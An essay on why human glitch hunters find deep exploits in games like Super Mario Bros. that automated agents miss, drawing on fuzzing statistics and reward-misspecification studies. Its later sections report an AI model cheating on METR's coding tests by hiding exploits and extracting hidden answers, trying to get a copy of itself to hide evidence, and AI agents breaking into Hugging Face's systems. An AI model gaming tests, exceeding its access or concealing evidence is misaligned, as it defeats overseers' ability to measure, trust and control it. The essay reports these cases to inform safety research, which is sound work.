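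People have been playing the original Super Mario Bros. since 1985, many of them in ways that no researcher would plan. Speedrun.com alone has 2.4 million registered users, according to Cook and colleagues. Rare accidents become likely with this much play.

Suppose an accident reveals a glitch once in every 100,000 hours of play. A million players who each play for ten hours will encounter it about 100 times between them. The Electronic Arts agent that learned to walk through a wall needed 88 million frames, or about 400 hours at 60 frames a second. Even if it played as people do, an agent would have about a 1 in 250 chance of encountering the accident in that time, and someone would still have to notice it.

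Some automated searches have been much longer. The hide-and-seek agents trained for about 91 billion steps before they first surfed on a box, which would be about 48 years of continuous play at 60 steps a second. But all their experience came from one small game, and training made them repeat whatever had worked. A million people with different habits will try more unusual things in the same total number of hours.

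Tool-assisted speedruns offer another measure of human effort. TASVideos lists a number of rerecords for each run, which is roughly how often its maker loaded a save state and recorded new inputs from there. These figures look comparable to the number of attempts in an automated search:

| Work | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| First complete ACE run of The Lost Levels | 6 | Rerecords |
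| Super Mario Bros. without the run button | 7,991 | Rerecords |
| Later ACE run of The Lost Levels | 70,432 | Rerecords |
| Language model with a scorer, Super Mario Land | About 220,000 | Replays of a complete attempt |
| Hide-and-seek agents before box surfing | About 380 million | Games of 240 steps |

The run with 70,432 rerecords improved the earlier one by nine frames. HappyLee and colleagues already knew the exploit, and much of the route came from a 2017 run. The first complete run, by alexyweb and colleagues, introduced the exploit to the site with only six rerecords. They are unlikely to have made a run of almost eight minutes in six attempts, so they presumably prepared the inputs elsewhere and copied them into a new file.

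Rerecords therefore mostly measure polishing, and they measure it inconsistently. In *Submission #10180*, HappyLee (2026) lists 7,991 rerecords for a kind of run he had worked on since 2008. A single rerecord may cover two frames or two minutes, and a person often studies the result before choosing the next input. Rerecord counts also leave out LuigiSidekick's accident, which took no rerecords, and the hours threecreepio spent reading code.

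The comparison between people and agents also favours people because researchers and journalists tend to choose successes as examples. The 2026 discovery is famous because it worked. threecreepio described a year of dead ends in the notes to the finished run, but if the last idea had failed too, few people would have read about them. For most games, nobody knows how many hunters have searched for a skip and found nothing. The warp in Tick Tock Clock is one of the few failures to become well known, because of the video and the $1,000 reward.

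Researchers have rarely tried to find glitches automatically, so there have been few chances for a famous success. Glitch hunters rarely use fuzzers. Forward and colleagues report that glitch hunters also rarely use symbolic execution, a method that works out which inputs would lead a program down a given path. Cook and colleagues found few technical papers on speedrunning. The closest earlier work that Fujinuma and colleagues could name was the PokéAgent Challenge, a 2025 competition with a speedrunning track.

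Some players have also used scripts to find glitches. In 2024 azer67 and EJ125 used one by TrogWW to find an easier way through a wall in The Wind Waker, and ZeldaSpeedRuns reports that players found many similar ways through walls with it around the same time. People already knew this kind of glitch, which uses the push from a bomb, so the script only had to find places and positions where it worked. This resembles the brute-force searches in Super Mario 64.

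### Separating the explanations

Knowledge probably accounts for the largest part of the gap in the deepest cases. In Super Mario Bros., threecreepio tried enemy combinations for months without success until the group understood how Buzzy Beetles turn and how the graphics chip responds. Murphy's program and the fuzzers made many more attempts and could save their progress, but they had no way to identify useless-looking memory changes that might matter later, and more attempts of the same kind wouldn't have fixed that.

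An agent in the usual Mario package can't press reset, however well it learns, so the interface fully explains why it misses arbitrary code execution (ACE). The interface explains little about the offline speedruns, where agents could time their inputs exactly but mostly improved the route they started with.

The hunters' goals are hard to separate from their knowledge. The Barrier Skip hunters could work towards a distant reward because they understood the game well enough to know what lay behind the barrier. The hockey experiment shows that changing the reward can help by itself, but few of the later agents found anything new that worked reliably.

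Language models that read code have found flaws in programs that experts had studied for decades. The best explanation for why they have found no glitches in old games is lack of effort, as there is no known serious attempt. Selection also makes the overall gap between human glitch hunters and automated agents look larger than it is, but nobody can say by how much without a record of failed human searches.

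An experiment could test these explanations with one language model and a game it has never seen. The researchers would take an old game, rearrange its levels and its memory, and plant several faults, some that pay off immediately and others that need long preparation. They would then vary three things:

- Half of the runs would include the disassembled program and a memory viewer, and the rest only the screen.
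- Half would allow both controllers, reset and save states, and the rest one controller and a fixed starting point.
- Half would ask the model to finish quickly, and the rest to investigate anything odd, whether or not it saved time.

This gives eight combinations, or 160 runs at 20 runs each. The researchers could measure effort by noting when each discovery came. If discoveries were still coming steadily at the end, the model probably needed more time. If they stopped early only in the runs without the program, knowledge would be the better explanation.

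Testing all eight combinations matters because the advantages may work only together, in which case adding them one at a time could make each look worthless. For example, a model that reads about the second controller can't use the information if it has only one, and a model with two controllers may never touch the second unless it has read the program.

Experienced glitch hunters should search the same modified game, some with their usual tools and others with only the screen and one controller. They would need the same number of hours, and the researchers would have to publish the searches that found nothing. If the hunters without tools also found only the short exploits, the agents' results so far would mostly reflect the conditions they worked under. If those hunters still found the deep ones, the agents lacked something people bring, such as experience of how other games break.

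## What the gap says about stronger optimizers

The gap between human glitch hunters and automated players could mean that deep exploits are too hard to reach to matter much in practice. Alternatively, stronger optimizers may reach them, since human players have proved that they exist. A more cautious view is that the gap is mainly a warning about testing, because a weak tester's failure to find exploits is little evidence about what a strong one would find.

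### The rising cost of new flaws

The case for dismissing deep exploits is that finding them takes too much computing, which researchers have measured for fuzzers. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used runs on almost 300 open-source programs to estimate how much more a fuzzer finds when it can run more tests. In one experiment, they ran the fuzzer LibFuzzer 20 times on each of 25 programs that contained a known security flaw, for up to six hours per run. They estimated how thousands of machines would perform by assuming, for example, that 64 machines would find in one minute a flaw that one machine found in 64 minutes. Real machines lose time sharing their discoveries, so they would need more computing than this estimate.

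Each time the number of machines doubled, testers found roughly the same number of additional flaws, so finding linearly more flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million, and finds five serious new ones in a month. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines would then find at most five more.

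They also estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding one. This seems too low by their own law, because five flaws per hundredfold increase, or about 6.6 doublings, would average about 0.75 flaws per doubling.

New flaws become so expensive because some are far rarer than others. If each test triggers a flaw with probability p, the chance of finding it within n tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This stays close to zero until n approaches 1/p, then rises quickly. Suppose a program has nine flaws. The most common one appears once in 100 tests, and each of the others is ten times as rare as the one before, down to one in 10 billion:

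| Tests | Chance of finding the one-in-a-million flaw | Average number of the nine flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3.7 |
| 1 million | 63% | 4.7 |
| 10 million | More than 99.9% | 5.7 |

Every tenfold increase in tests adds one flaw. This law depends on how the flaws' probabilities are spread. If all the flaws were equally rare, the number found would rise roughly in proportion to the number of tests until most of the flaws had been found.

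Finding a known flaw again is much easier than finding a new one. Böhme and Falk estimate that 512 machines would need less than a minute to find the flaws that one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. In games it is easier still, because players who read about an exploit don't have to search at all. The view that deep exploits matter little is therefore much weaker when many people search and publish what they find, since only one of them has to succeed. It is reasonable for a single tester with a fixed method and a small budget.

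### What a better method changes

Böhme and Falk kept the method fixed, but a better method changes the probabilities. If new feedback makes a one-in-a-million flaw appear once in a thousand tests, it speeds up finding that flaw as much as using a thousand times as many machines would. Saving each correct frame of a ten-frame trick helps far more, because it cuts a hopeless search to about a second. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results, Cornelius Aschermann, who helped develop IJON and Nyx-Net, replied that better feedback and better ways of altering inputs can reduce the work required "by orders of magnitude".

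Making a program testable can also matter more than improving the search. Schumilo and colleagues write that fuzzing any application for the first time is likely to uncover many security problems. They think recent improvements to fuzzing algorithms have had less practical effect than new ways to reach untested programs. If old games are similar, the first serious search with good tools could find many glitches without a better optimizer.

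Even an unchanged fuzzer can suddenly start reaching new code faster, because it builds on its own discoveries. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images, and forecast how much of the code it would run. After ten minutes AFL had run 70.5% of the code's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but AFL reached 83.3%. Most of his other forecasts were within about one percentage point. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, describe the general problem, which is that a fuzzer that learns from earlier tests becomes more likely to find a particular error as the run goes on.

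An optimizer has also caught up with centuries of human discovery in the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero learned the game by playing against itself for 40 days. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, one of the researchers behind it, as saying that it discovered all the joseki, or standard sequences of corner moves, that people played, and later dropped some in favour of its own. But every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, and a slightly better corner sequence wins slightly more often, whereas the first half of a deep glitch usually brings no such advantage.

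A stronger optimizer may also have no reason to use a deep exploit, or no way to perform it. The method for running code in the original Super Mario Bros. saves no time, and it needs a reset button that agents usually don't have.

Human discoveries prove that these exploits exist in these games for a player with the right controls. Whether a particular optimizer will reach them depends on which buttons it can press, what it is rewarded for, and whether it can recognise partial progress.

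### What a clean test can rule out

Testers have a way to estimate how much they are still missing. Suppose a tester runs a game a million times and sorts the runs by the behaviour they show. Five behaviours appear in exactly one run each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new behaviour is the number of behaviours seen once divided by the number of runs:

5 / 1,000,000 = five in a million.

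According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, the estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I.J. Good, who worked together on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher.

To see why it works, we can treat a run picked at random from the million as if it had come last. Its behaviour would have been new only if no other run showed it. That is true of just five runs, so the chance of picking one is five in a million.

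Böhme applied this to the image library. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the program had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million. After a week and 973 million inputs, AFL had found an estimated 99.7% of the paths it could reach, and no input had caused a crash.

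Böhme points out that such figures cover only the inputs AFL can produce by altering its starting files with its own methods. They are a fair guide to another run of the same length only if the program, fuzzer and starting files are also the same.

An agent in the usual Mario package could play a billion games and eventually stop showing new behaviours. The estimated chance of seeing another would then be close to zero, which would be right for that agent. But it wouldn't apply to a player who used the second controller and pressed reset, because the agent can't produce those inputs. The estimate also depends on what the tester counts as a behaviour. If the tester compares only screens, a change in a hidden value never counts as new.

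A clean result is stronger evidence that a program has no exploit if the tester would probably have found one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a program contains a deep exploit. A clean result lowers that probability to about 9% if the tester would find the exploit 90% of the time, but only to about 49% if the tester would find it 5% of the time. Running a weak tester for longer helps if it could eventually find the exploit, but not if the exploit requires a button the tester can't press.

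Even for the same tester, the estimate can be badly off. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program with a rarely used branch about 1,000 pieces of code long. When the hundredth test enters this branch, the number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate is this number divided by the 100 tests, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such piece, which gives 3 in 100. On eight real programs, the typical error of their method was a fifth of Good-Turing's.

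Games have branches like this too, since a player who enters the Minus World for the first time runs into many new things at once. The correction improves the estimate for the tester who did the work, but it still can't be used to predict what a stronger tester would find. The cautious view of testing is therefore the best supported of the three.

### Sudden switches to a flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens as the optimizer gets stronger in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by training agents of different sizes on deliberately flawed rewards. They designed nine such rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Each flawed reward resembled a true reward but measured the wrong thing or gave something the wrong weight. Depending on the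 task, the largest neural network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The researchers then measured how well each trained network did by the true reward.

In one traffic task, cars joined a highway from a side road. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the agents earned reward for a high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the side road.

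For example, suppose eleven cars all drive at 20 metres per second, but if one stays where it is, the other ten drive at 25. Keeping that car stopped raises the average speed of all eleven from 20 to about 22.7, although its passengers never arrive.

For five of the nine rewards, stronger agents scored worse on the true reward. In four of these, the change came abruptly at a certain network size, where the flawed reward rose quickly and the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and conclude that extrapolating from visible trends wouldn't catch every such case.

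Finer control had a similar effect to larger networks. When Pan and colleagues let traffic agents choose their acceleration more precisely, the flawed reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. Many game-playing agents can act only every four or five frames, so giving them finer control might reveal exploits even without a better learning method.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" also tested three methods for automatically detecting the harmful behaviour, each of which compared a network's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. On the merging task, the methods scored between 53% and 71% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. They did better on some other tasks, but each scored below 60% on at least one. Comparison with a weaker agent was therefore an unreliable way to detect a stronger agent's harmful behaviour.

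These results are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were tiny. The trusted network in the merging task had a single layer of four units. The exploit was also shallow, since a stopped car raises the average speed almost immediately. The experiment shows that behaviour can change suddenly as an optimizer improves, but it doesn't test whether stronger optimizers find exploits that need long preparation.

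### A measurement distorted by cheating

A much stronger system caused a similar problem in June 2026, when METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

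METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
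|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably, and excluding the attempts where the model cheated removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR believed, based on other test results and the long-term trend, that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its competitors. So the 270-hour figure doesn't mean the model could finish a project that takes a person seven working weeks.

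The hidden exploits resemble a deep glitch in that an intermediate submission presumably gained little by itself and helped only when the model used what it had learned. METR doesn't describe how many steps the exploits took, so they may still have been much simpler than anything in the Mario games.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. This suggests the tests contained loopholes that earlier models used less often. It isn't clear whether those models failed to find the loopholes or were less inclined to use them, because METR thinks a model's tendencies and the wording of its instructions also affect how much it cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

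In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A clean result from a strong model can also be misleading. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. A game tester using a weak agent only has to worry about glitches it missed, but a model like this might also find a glitch and conceal it.

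### Limits of the comparison with games

Old consoles make some exploits unusually easy because they don't separate data from instructions. Modern computers can mark parts of memory as data and prevent them from running as instructions, which would block the simplest versions of the Mario exploits. A forecast based only on arbitrary code execution in old games would therefore exaggerate the danger to newer software.

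But memory protection doesn't stop every attack. Schumilo and colleagues note that many network services are still written in languages that leave memory safety to the programmer, and AI systems have already combined several flaws to get around the protections in Linux. Memory protection also wouldn't prevent a wall jump or an invisible vine, because the game only runs its own instructions in those glitches. They are more like a loophole in a reward, where nothing breaks but the result isn't what the designers wanted.

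Games are also unusually easy to search because they are deterministic and players can return to a save state. Network software is much less predictable because background tasks run at different times and one test can leave behind files that affect the next.

Schumilo and colleagues removed much of this difficulty by running the software in a virtual machine and restoring a snapshot of the whole system after each test. An attacker who has a copy of a program could do the same in private and make only the last attempt on the real target. This doesn't work for a market, a hospital or a company network that nobody can copy. Even a perfect copy may not be enough. The finished Super Mario Bros. run fails on some real consoles because of small timing differences.

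Another objection is that many tasks may not contain a deep exploit. Games have hundreds of interacting objects and a lot of hidden state, but a short program that adds two numbers leaves almost no room for an exploit.

Pan and colleagues' results give this objection some support, because four of their nine flawed rewards did no harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, the true reward was the game's score, which normally comes from shooting, but the researchers rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less, but they flew better and survived longer, so they scored more by passing checkpoints.

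Yet the same task also contained a bug that nobody had planted. Some agents found a way to stop the plane at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running, which let them survive without shooting or flying anywhere. The task could therefore be exploited even though the larger networks did well on average.

Testing can't prove that a program has no flaws, and mathematical proof has limits too. Böhme mentions a hacker who stole $31 million in 2017 through the blockchain platform Ethereum. Researchers had proved the protocol secure, but the program implementing it had a flaw. A proof about the rules of Super Mario Bros. could fail in a similar way if it left out how the graphics chip responds when the processor reads from it.

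### What a forecaster can infer

The human discoveries are strong evidence that complicated programs can contain exploits that years of ordinary use don't reveal. They don't give the probability that any particular program has one, because nobody has counted the failed searches. A forecaster should estimate a higher probability for a program that has a lot of hidden state or shares code with a program known to have an exploit, as the original Super Mario Bros. does with The Lost Levels. A test that finds nothing should lower the estimate only to the extent that the tester was capable of finding the exploit.

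Predicting when an optimizer will find an exploit is easier if its method stays the same. If the last tenfold increase in tests produced two new flaws, two more is a reasonable guess for the next. But Böhme notes that ecologists, who developed this kind of extrapolation to estimate the number of unseen species, normally extrapolate only to twice their sample size. The guess is of little use if the optimizer gains access to the program's code, the ability to return to saved states, or a better signal of progress. Watching for such changes, and for the first expensive attempt on an old game, is more useful than extending a graph of past scores.

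When a program has a thousand flaws of very different rarity, the number found rises steadily as testing increases, but the chance of finding any particular one can go from low to almost certain over a short stretch. In the table of nine flaws, running 100 times as many tests raises the chance of finding the one-in-a-million flaw from 10% to more than 99.9%. If the number of tests doubled every six months, this would take a little over three years. A method that made each test 100 times as likely to find the flaw would have the same effect immediately.

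A discovery like this may come with little warning. A deep exploit often leaves the score unchanged until the last step, so an optimizer with a flat score may still be close to finding one. Someone who wants earlier evidence has to record what the optimizer changes along the way, such as values in memory, and know enough about the program to recognise which changes matter.
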